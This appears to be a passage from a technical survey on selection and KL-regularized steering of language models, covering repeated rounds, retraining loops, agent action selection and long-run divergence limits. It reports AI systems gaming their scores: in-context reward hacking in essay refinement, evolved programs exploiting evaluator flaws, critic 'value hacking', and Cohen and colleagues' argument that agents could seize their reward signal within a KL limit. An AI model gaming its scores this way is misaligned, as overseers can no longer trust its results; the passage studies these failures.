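This comparison also doesn't show how judged quality changes as selection gets stronger. When Son and colleagues raised the number of candidates per block from 2 to 16, the steered responses' scores moved further from the unsteered model's. But those scores came from the same reward models that supplied the networks' training targets, so a flaw in the reward models would have gone unnoticed.

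Changing the block length gives a better test of the networks that predict the scores, since the reward of the finished response can reveal their mistakes. On the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, win rates rose as the block length fell from 256 tokens to 64 and then to 16. On UltraFeedback, the gain in the worst-scoring objective was largest for blocks of 16 and 32 tokens. Blocks of 4 tokens allow about four times as much divergence as blocks of 16, but they produced a smaller gain. Son and colleagues suggest that the networks may be poor at predicting how such short blocks will affect the final reward. Selecting more often with an imperfect predictor reduced the benefit here, though it's unclear whether the predictor was exploitable or just too noisy to be useful.

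Two experiments described earlier show other kinds of damage. Using best-of-8 on each token removed most of the variety in the bracket task, and a particle filter that selected after every step did no better than best-of-n on hard maths problems. Finding the point where true quality starts to fall would require varying the strength of step-level selection while holding the scorer and block length fixed, which neither experiment did.

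## What happens when mild selection is repeated in rounds?

Repeated rounds of mild selection add up to strong selection if each round starts from the last one's result. This section considers a loop that mildly improves a complete output and feeds it back in, whereas the previous section counted choices within a single output.

Suppose each round tilts the previous round's distribution by exp(r/β). After k rounds, the distribution is

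pₖ(y) = p(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β) / Zₖ

Each round divides by a normalizing constant that is the same for every output, so the constants merge into one. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a training method that repeatedly fits a model to its own reweighted outputs. Ten rounds therefore equal one tilt ten times as strong, with β/10 in place of β.

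In the example from the first section, with answers A, B and C worth 0, 1 and 2, rounds at the mild setting β = 4 give:

| Rounds | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) | KL from previous round (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.291 | 0.075 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.273 | 0.665 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 0.01 |

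Each of the ten rounds moves the model at most 0.02 nats from the previous round's model, and these divergences sum to only 0.16 nats, but the final model is 1.59 nats from the base model. Divergences can be summed over the tokens of a response but not over rounds. While the total tilt is still mild, the divergence from the base model grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Other selection rules compound too. If a model learns to reproduce the winners of best-of-2 exactly, running best-of-2 on that model is the same as running best-of-4 on the base model. Ten such rounds are the same as best-of-1,024. After ten rounds, a quantilizer that keeps the top half of the previous round's distribution is left with the top 1/1,024 of the original.

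None of this happens if every round tilts the original base model, because every round then has the same target. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats this as a choice of reference model. A fixed reference keeps the model near its starting point, while updating the reference every round limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total.

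Moving the reference lets later samples come from a better model. Shu and colleagues prove that, for the same number of samples, updating the model between batches makes at least one success more likely. Suppose one in a thousand of the base model's outputs succeeds, with reward 1 for success and β = 0.5. Five batches of 100 from the base model contain a success 39% of the time. With an exact tilt after each batch, the success rate reaches 75% by the fifth batch, so at least one sample almost certainly succeeds.

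But exact tilts are a strong assumption here, because 90% of the time the first batch contains no success to learn from. Moving the reference is more useful when the score gives partial credit or successes are less rare.

### Retraining on selected outputs

In a retraining loop, the tilt accumulates in the model's weights. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies how this could happen unintentionally. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four images per request, and users pick one to enlarge. The enlarged images went into a public dataset, which later models may train on.

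In one model of repeated selection, a person sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r). The next model trains on the picks. Each round is soft best-of-n with β = 1. As K grows, t rounds approach a single tilt with β = 1/t.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises every round by at least

(K − 1)/K · (variance of exp(r)) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward the initial model can reach. The average therefore converges to its maximum and the variance goes to zero. The theorem has four conditions:

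- The reward has an upper limit r*, and the initial model has some chance of getting arbitrarily close to it.
- The same reward governs the picks in every round.
- Each new model reproduces the distribution of picked outputs exactly.
- Training uses only picked outputs.

If the initial model also has a positive chance of producing outputs that score exactly r*, the loop converges to the initial model restricted to those top-scoring outputs. The loop can't produce anything better than the initial model already could.

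Convergence can be fast even when preferences are weak. Suppose 1% of a model's images have some feature, and people prefer an image with it to one without it 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. If people choose from four images each round, the share with the feature rises to 1.9% after one round, 21% after five and 92% after ten.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Each round generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Repeated selection compounded this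 unintended preference, and the class proportions grew steadily more uneven.

### Revising text within a context window

A model can also revise its own work repeatedly without any change to its weights. The draft and the conversation about it carry over from round to round. Researchers call it in-context reward hacking when the score improves but the work doesn't.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested repeated refinement on 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and gave feedback, and another copy rewrote it, five times in all. They varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see, which gave 92 sequences of essays per model. Three human annotators graded each essay using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence.

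With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off at a high value, while human scores fell in the last round. Humans saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. The gap between the judge's and human scores was clear when the judge and the writer were given the same number of earlier rounds, and larger when both were given three rounds instead of one. It was not statistically significant when they were given different numbers of rounds. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human scores for its later essays were rising.

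Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies drift toward text that both overrate. But they also found that the same model gave scores close to the human ones when it scored each essay without the conversation, which fits this explanation poorly. The judge's standard seems to have shifted as the conversation grew. If so, the loop was not repeatedly tilting toward one fixed reward.

They also describe a concurrent experiment by another team, in which a model revised tweets to increase engagement, using feedback from simulated readers. The tweets became more toxic as engagement rose. The toxicity was a harmful side effect of pursuing the score, whereas in the essay experiment the score itself stopped tracking the rubric.

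*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar failure in a production system that revised its own instructions. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. A bad revision to shared instructions affects every later output rather than a single essay, but people can read the instructions and restore an earlier version.

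Using a different model as the judge may not be enough. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) finds that when models learn from the verdicts of a judge that has no reference answer, the resulting errors also fool judges from other model families.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search accumulates improvements in a population of programs. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes modified versions. An automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones are used in later rounds. Because the prompt changes, this isn't purely a tilt of the base model. A program that the model would almost never write from the task description alone can be a likely edit of a program already in the population.

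The results include an algorithm that multiplies 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, which the white paper *AlphaEvolve* presents as an improvement on Strassen's 1969 method. Google DeepMind (2025) also applied the system to more than 50 open mathematical problems, matching the best known result on about 75% of them and improving on it in 20%.

To tell whether repeated selection was responsible for a result, we need to compare it with drawing many independent samples. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made this comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine of AlphaEvolve's problems and a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, on four of the nine. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, independent sampling 438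 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its lead can't be attributed to selection alone.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving evolution and independent sampling the same number of tokens. It tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks with GPT-5 mini, using 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination of method and task. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample because its prompt included earlier programs. After matching for tokens, evolution's advantage was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations, including one where it was slightly behind.

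The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. On these, evolution beat independent sampling by 23% to 28%. The last doubling of the number of independent samples had improved their best result by 1.37%. If every further doubling did the same, closing a 23% gap would take about 15 doublings, or more than 30,000 times as many samples. Repeated selection can therefore produce much better results than independent sampling, but only on tasks where editing a good program keeps improving it.

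Less selection accumulates than the number of rounds suggests. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) traced 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on maths tasks and four on programming contests. Most of the other rounds went into dead-end branches, and in a typical run about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

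Evolution also spreads programs that exploit flaws in the score. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, one program scored five times as high as the best independent sample by scheduling only three transactions. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used this trick. After Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, evolution's lead on that task fell to between 2% and 4%. Pelleriti and colleagues found a subtler version in programming contests, where two of the four systems overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the problems.

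### What stops the accumulation

**Fresh data.** Suppose a share c of each round's training data consists of picked outputs and the rest comes from the original model. Picking one output from K makes any output at most K times likelier, so if M is the largest ratio between the current model's probabilities and the original's, the next round's ratio is at most

(1 − c) + c · K · M

If c is below 1/K, this never exceeds (1 − c)/(1 − cK), however many rounds follow. With K = 4 and c = 20%, no output becomes more than four times as likely as it was, and the divergence stays below 1.4 nats. Ferbach and colleagues prove an equivalent bound. When they trained on CIFAR-10 with one-third picked images and two-thirds real ones, the reward rose and then levelled off, and the classes stayed roughly balanced. Fresh data offers less protection if someone manipulates the picks. *Self-Consuming Generative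 Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data didn't prevent the resulting drift.

Repeated tilting stops changing the model once all its outputs have the same score. Capping the score makes this happen sooner. If 10% of the base model's outputs reach the cap, endless tilting converges to the base model restricted to that 10%, which is a 0.1-quantilizer. The quantilizer's guarantee about hidden harms therefore holds after any number of rounds. Without a cap, repeated tilting keeps narrowing the model toward the highest-scoring outputs, including any that score well because of a flaw in the score.

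For rewards between 0 and R, the earlier limit on how much a tilt can multiply hidden harm becomes exp(kR/β) after k rounds. In the example with three answers, this limit rises from 1.6 after one round to 148 after ten. Stopping early may sacrifice little performance. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) found that on one task the best number of rounds was well below the usual number, and that starting more separate runs was a better use of the budget.

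**A fixed reference model** prevents accumulation only if it stays fixed across releases. If a developer tilts each new model from the previous release, every release counts as another round, even if each training run keeps its own reference fixed. A limit on rounds also has to include the rounds that produced the starting model.

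## What changes when an environment replies between steps?

When an environment replies between steps, an agent chooses its actions but not the replies, so a correct tilt reweights only the actions. Tilting whole trajectories also reweights the replies, so an agent that picks its actions this way acts as if favorable replies were more likely than they are.

The problem doesn't arise in ordinary text generation, where the model writes every token itself. For an agent, let sₜ be everything it has seen before action aₜ, including replies such as web pages or error messages. The base probability of a trajectory is then

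p(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · p(a₂ | s₂) · p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

The agent controls only the first and third of these factors. Multiplying the whole product by exp(r/β) and normalizing once changes all of them.

### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.6, and the gamble gives 1 or 0 with equal chance, so it averages 0.5. The base model picks each action half the time, and β = 0.1.

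The naive trajectory tilt gives the safe action a weight of exp(0.6/0.1), or about 403. It gives the gamble the average of exp(1/0.1) and exp(0), or about 11,014, which is about 27 times as much.

The correct action tilt averages over the replies before exponentiating. The gamble's weight is then exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, and the safe action's weight is about 2.7 times as large.

| Method | Picks the gamble | Average reward under the target distribution | Average reward in practice |
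|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Naive trajectory tilt | 96.5% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Correct action tilt | 26.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The naive tilt does worse than no steering. In its target distribution the gamble almost never loses, but the real coin still comes up tails half the time. A milder tilt helps only if it is very mild, because the naive version favors the gamble at every β below about 1.2. The correct version favors the safe action at every β.

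### Two formulas for scoring an action

This error is well known in control as inference, a framework that treats choosing actions as a probability calculation. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a yes-or-no variable to each step for whether the step was "optimal", with yes more likely when the reward is high. Conditioning on yes at every step gives the naive trajectory tilt.

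Let U(s) be the soft value of a state, written β log V in earlier sections, and let Q(s, a) be the score of an action. Both versions of the tilt choose actions in the same way:

U(s) = β log Σ p(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π(a | s) = p(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − U(s))/β)

They differ in how they calculate Q from the possible next states s′:

- naive: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log E[exp(U(s′)/β)]
- correct: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[U(s′)]

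Both averages are over the environment's replies. These formulas are called backups because the calculation works backwards from the last step. Levine writes them with β = 1 and equally likely actions, and the versions here add β and the base model.

The naive formula scores the gamble at 0.93 instead of 0.5. Levine explains that the naive tilt in effect lets the agent control the environment, subject to a penalty. A coin that always lands heads diverges from a fair one by log 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.07, which leaves 0.93 of the winner's reward of 1. Even a plan that needs five coin tosses in a row to land heads, a 3% chance, scores 0.65 and beats the certain 0.6.

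The standard fix holds the environment's probabilities at their true values and optimizes only the action probabilities. The objective becomes expected reward minus β times the divergence of the action choices, and its solution uses the second formula. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the original error "optimism bias" and illustrates it with a lottery, where wanting to win shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the odds. If every action has only one possible reply, the two formulas agree.

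### Particle methods for agents

Selecting on luck is legitimate when someone can run many copies of the environment and keep one that succeeded. If a developer tries an unreliable installation in ten copies of a software project, they can keep a copy where it worked. But if they instead repeat the actions that worked on a live system, the installation may fail.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies SMC to agents. Each particle is a copy of the agent with its own environment, and a trained network supplies the intermediate scores. The method doesn't need the language model's probabilities, so it works with models available only through a commercial interface. It beat prompting methods in simulated shopping, science experiments and Minecraft-style crafting, and with enough computation it also beat GRPO.

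Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's replies as part of the agent's policy, so when replies are random, their target is the naive tilt. Their network learns to predict the average reward, which makes its scores less optimistic. But the intermediate scores cancel in sequential Monte Carlo, and with enough copies the final reward determines the result.

A particle method could aim at the correct target instead. It would multiply a copy's weight by exp((Q(s, a) − U(s))/β) for each action and leave the weight unchanged when the environment replies. Two copies that took the same gamble would then have the same weight, whether they won or lost.

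*Fleet of Agents* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier particle method, also merges the agent's choices with the environment's replies. It can copy any state that an agent has visited, with a penalty for older states, so the group can recover from a shared mistake. In a single run on 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, it solved 76, compared with 74 for a tree search that cost about 19% more. Its selection weights don't divide out earlier scores, so good early states can count repeatedly.

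### What the environment allows

All these methods need an environment that a program can copy mid-run. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, call an environment non-serializable if a program can't save its state and return to it later. Their main example is the Docker container, an isolated workspace in which many coding agents run. Tools for saving containers can lose shared memory and break the links between running programs. Repeating the earlier actions in a fresh container is slow and may lead to a different state, because timing and outside systems vary.

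*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) makes the same distinction between its test environments. An agent that only reads a database can branch freely, but one that runs terminal commands changes its environment, which rules out tree search. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) avoided this problem for web agents by assuming that each action has one fixed result and that the agent can backtrack.

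| What a program can do with the environment | Example | Choose among whole runs | SMC or tree search | Choose each action before executing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy it at any point | Read-only database | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only restart it | Coding task in a container | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neither | User's own computer, payments, sent messages | No | No | Yes |

An agent can't send a customer five versions of an email and keep the one that got the best answer. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make this point in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* about agents on personal computers, where the user's machine is the only sandbox. The agent therefore has to select each action before taking it. One advantage is that the selector hasn't seen the reply, so it can't favor an action that got a good reply by luck.

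One way to judge an action is to simulate the reply, but any error in the simulator then becomes an error in the score. If a simulator gives the gamble a 70% chance of winning, even the correct formula favors it over the safe action by 2.7 to 1.

Simulation can also bring the optimism back. Suppose an agent chooses between one safe action and four different gambles, each with a 50% chance of winning, and a perfect simulator samples one reply for each action. At least one gamble wins in simulation 94% of the time, so the agent nearly always gambles, but it wins only half of those gambles in reality. Averaging several simulated replies per action would reduce this error.

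*Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) addresses a different simulator error in robots. Its model proposes four candidates, each a short series of movements paired with an imagined video of the result. One score rates progress in the last imagined frame. Another measures how closely the proposed movements match those inferred from the video, which can expose a video that shows success the movements wouldn't cause. An unlikely future can still pass this check.

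### Choosing each action or choosing a whole run

Three groups have compared the two kinds of selection directly. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), from OPPO, used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and other tools. Zainullina and colleagues used 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real software bugs. They made both kinds of selection with a critic, a model they trained to predict from an action whether the run will succeed. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested terminal tasks in *Mid-Harness*, and the agent's own model compared candidates in pairs.

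The table gives success rates, with the number of candidate actions or runs in brackets.

| Test and model | No selection | Each action | Whole runs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, GPT-4.1 | 55.8% | 58.8% (4) | 63.0% (4) | not tested |
| SWE-bench, tuned Qwen 72B | 22.8% | 32.4% (4) | 32.3% (5) | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench, GPT-4o | 22.0% | 29.2% (4) | 34.0% (5) | 40.0% |
| Terminal, TMAX-4B | 38.8% | 41.5% (8) | 34.7% (3) | 39.8% |
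| Terminal, TMAX-9B | 50.0% | 54.8% (8) | 55.1% (3) | 61.2% |
| Terminal, TMAX-27B | 71.1% | 73.1% (8) | 73.5% (3) | 77.6% |

Neither action selection nor whole-run selection is consistently better. Whole-run selection was clearly ahead on GAIA and with GPT-4o, and in three of the other rows the two were within half a point. On GAIA's hardest level, action selection did better, 38.5% against 30.8%, but the difference is only two questions. Combining the two gave the best result in four of the five rows where researchers tried it, though it took more computation. The gains add up partly because the two methods work at different times. Choosing an action can prevent a mistake that would spoil the rest of the run, while choosing among finished runs uses everything the environment sent back.

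Whole-run selection also needs a fresh environment for every run. Kang and colleagues trained a copy of TMAX-9B as a verifier that imitates the comparisons of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. With this verifier, action selection reached 57.1% in a single environment. Choosing among five whole runs matched that score but used about three times as many tokens.

### The selector matters more than the number of candidates

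Whole-run selection fails if the agent can't recognize its best run. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the chance of at least one success kept rising with more runs, but a deployed agent has no answer key and must commit to one run. Letting TMAX-4B choose among three of its own runs lowered its success rate by four points. On GAIA, a majority vote over four runs scored 56.8%, barely above the baseline, while asking a model to compare all four scored 63.0%.

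The same is true of actions. When TMAX-9B picked from its own candidate commands, going from four candidates to eight raised its success rate only from 49.3% to 51.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol picked from TMAX-9B's candidates instead, the success rate was 64.6% with four and 68.0% with eight. TMAX-9B was already proposing useful commands but often failed to pick them.

Much of that difficulty lies in predicting how the environment will reply, which a verifier has to do even if it never simulates the reply explicitly. Kang and colleagues had another model examine cases where their trained verifier disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol and was clearly wrong. In 67.4% of these cases, the verifier had wrongly predicted what a command would do or whether it could run.

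More candidates can make things worse. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had a web agent propose several actions at each step and execute the most common one. This resembles low temperature applied to each step, since it favours whatever the model was already likely to do. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
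|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that votes on Online-Mind2Web were split among different wordings of the same action. Asking the model to reason about five candidates and choose one, instead of counting votes, raised the result there from 20.2% to 27.4%. On WebArena-Lite this made almost no difference, and the model sometimes rejected a correct action that nearly all the candidates agreed on. The Online-Mind2Web figures come from single runs graded by another language model.

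Choosing actions with a trained critic can favor those the critic overrates, an effect Zainullina and colleagues call value hacking. When they used their critic to choose actions, its average scores for failed runs rose. Success stopped improving at eight candidates per action.

### How many steps agents take

Lee and colleagues report averages of 8 to 12 steps per task on WebArena-Lite and 17.4 on Online-Mind2Web. Terminal tasks take longer. In November 2026, Bhandari and colleagues measured two open models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Without selection, the models averaged 65 and 70 turns per attempt, where a turn is one action and its reply.

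They then had a stronger model choose among four or eight candidate actions at every turn. The results below are averages over two selectors, except in the last column, which gives the range between them.

| Model | Candidates | Success | Average turns | Output tokens compared with no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6 to 3.9 times |
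| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7% | 35 | 5.6 to 6.3 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2 to 5.7 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2 to 8.7 times |

Runs became 40% to 50% shorter because the selectors tended to pick commands that did several things at once and avoided repeating failed ones. For K2-Horizon, most of the gain came because fewer runs broke down or ran out of space for text, while wrong submissions stayed at about 20%. Some of the improvement may also come from the selectors' own ability, since one of them, Kimi-K3, solves about 88% of these tasks by itself.

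Even the shortened runs allow a lot of optimization. Under the limit for blockwise best-of-n, choosing among eight actions at each of 34 turns can move an agent up to 41 nats from its base model, compared with at most 0.43 nats for choosing among three whole runs.

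## Does a limit on divergence from the base model hold over long runs?

A model can stay within a divergence limit for a whole run and still behave in ways that people never would. Some changes in behaviour add divergence once, when the model switches to them, and almost none afterwards. A fixed limit for the whole run may be large enough to allow the switch, and a limit that grows with every step eventually will be.

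*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers limit divergence from a base model because it imitates people, whom they trust not to do certain things, but that the limit measures distance from the base model rather than from the people it imitates.

### Why an imitator leaves room for behaviour it never saw

Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and a model imitating that person presses it 1% of the time. The usual training objective barely penalizes this error, because KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. A steered model that always presses the button has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the person.

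More careful imitation doesn't remove this problem. Training data can't show for certain what people would do in a situation unlike those it covers, so an imitator has to assign some probability to many behaviours. Cohen and colleagues argue that simple behaviours should get a relatively large share of that probability, because a good predictor gives more weight to simple explanations.

"Never say anything" is a simple behaviour. Suppose a base model imitating a teacher gives probability e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000, to a teacher who never speaks. Otherwise it expects each reply to be empty 5% of the time. If steering makes every reply empty, the divergence builds up like this:

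| Reply | Base model's probability that it is empty | Total divergence so far (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.99 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 5.97 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 8.68 |
| 4 | 30% | 9.87 |
| 5 | 89% | 9.99 |
| 6 | 99.4% | 10.00 |
| 100 | 100% | 10.00 |

Each empty reply is evidence that this teacher is a silent one, so the base model soon assigns high probability to more silence. The total divergence stays at 10 nats whether the conversation has ten replies or ten thousand. If the base model's predictions did not depend on earlier replies, every empty reply would add another 3 nats.

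The leftover probability does little harm while the model only imitates, because the silent teacher then appears in one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even very advanced imitation of humans probably doesn't pose a risk of human extinction. The danger here comes from adding an optimizer that searches for the rare behaviour.

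### A bound that doesn't depend on the length of the run

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealized imitator, written ξ, that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator takes a weighted average of the predictions of all possible programs. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive.

Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be a rule that scores the agent's whole history between 0 and 1, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Theorem 1 says that for any score v below the best achievable expected score, there is a policy π that expects to score more than v and satisfies

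KL(π‖ξ) < Δ · log 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(history)) + d

Here ξ(history) is the probability that the imitator gave to everything so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. We can choose v freely to make the third term small. The paper states a looser bound, Δ/log 2, but its proof gives the one above.

The proof has four steps:

1. For each program in the mixture, write a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens and then follows π.
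2. The twin is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. The two programs agree on everything before E, so no amount of training data changes this ratio.
4. Once E happens, the twins hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight, and all of them predict π. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times its probability under π.

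The number of remaining steps doesn't appear in the bound, though a score that covers a million steps may take a few more bits to describe, at most, than one that covers a thousand. So an agent that follows π for ten times as long doesn't need ten times the divergence.

More training data helps only by including simple events that could otherwise serve as E, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it exhausts them extraordinarily slowly. For example, reaching step 10¹⁰⁰ is unprecedented but easy to describe. A policy can copy the base model until such an event and save its whole divergence allowance for afterwards.

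The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy fits within the limit, but it doesn't show that the policy is harmful. The concern is about agents that could get the highest reward by taking control of their own reward signal. The limit was meant to exclude near-optimal policies for these agents.

The theorem also doesn't show that small limits fail. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, and a limit of 100 nats would exclude this construction. Under the earlier best-of-n bound, choosing among eight actions per turn could reach 693 nats after about 576 turns.

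Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximize the flawed score become more likely, even if the base model is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the base model gives zero probability.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's replies, and a trained agent wrote the teacher's by adjusting Mixtral's token probabilities. The agent's reward was a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply sounded.

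Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent could use a total of 10 or 20 nats of divergence at any point in it. The researchers had first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the penalty became too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to stop this kept the agent from learning anything.

With a limit of 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Short turns also left room for more rewards in the conversation, and the agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit in even more. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't guarantee silence or change the spacing, but it used nearly all of the permitted divergence to make silence more common. A large part of the divergence came in the first few replies.

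GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the more heavily optimized teacher, with margins of error of about 2 to 5 percentage points:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

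Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. Their claim is plausible, but it is a guess about the training data, and web text may contain many blank transcripts and templates.

They also retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total limits, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat limit and more frequent with the 20-nat limit, whereas they should have become rarer if divergence per token determined how strange the text looked. The switch to empty replies uses the same amount of divergence in a longer conversation, but more of the conversation comes after it.

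The experiment covers only one base model, one reward and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that switching to a new behaviour adds to the divergence only once, but not the claim that near-optimal policies are generally simple.

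### Limits per step and limits per run

A fixed limit per step allows more total divergence on longer runs. If the unused part of each step's limit carries over, the agent can use all of it on a single switch in behavior. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence. A fixed total is stricter on long runs, but it can still allow a lasting change, as their 20-nat agent shows.

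A fixed β doesn't solve this either if rewards accumulate. Suppose each empty reply in the earlier example earns 0.1 more than an ordinary one, and β = 1. The whole-sequence tilt multiplies the odds of a silent teacher by exp(0.1) for every reply. The chance of silence is then 0.7% in a conversation of 50 replies, 50% in one of 100 and 99.3% in one of 150. Keeping silence equally unlikely in longer conversations would require a larger β.

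A strict cap on each step, with no saving of unused divergence for later steps, gives some protection because no single step can make the whole switch. Best-of-8 makes any one reply at most eight times as likely. But the switch can build up over several replies. If a selector picks an empty reply whenever one of its eight drafts is empty, the chance of permanent silence in the example rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 22.

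### Does the argument apply to steering during generation?

The theorem applies to steering during generation as well as to training, because it concerns only the resulting distribution. Continuing also adds little divergence in both cases, because the base model gives the same predictions for a given text however that text was steered.

The agents had millions of training steps to find the switch by learning that early silence led to later reward. A sampler can choose only among the candidates it draws, and it will favour the first empty reply only if that reply scores well immediately or the score reflects the reward expected later.

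*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, provides some evidence that a few choices can redirect a whole response. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning. In one version, the next-token probabilities had barely changed at more than 98% of positions. The changes were largest, on average, near the start of a response.

The team then let the base model write answers to AIME 2024 problems but took a token from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. Changing an average of 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, about the same as the trained model's. Doing the reverse, with 29 base-model tokens placed in the trained model's answers, removed the whole gain. A low average divergence per token can therefore come with a large change in results. But accuracy rose gradually with the number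 of swaps, which looks more like a series of small redirections than one permanent switch.

### Later tests and replies

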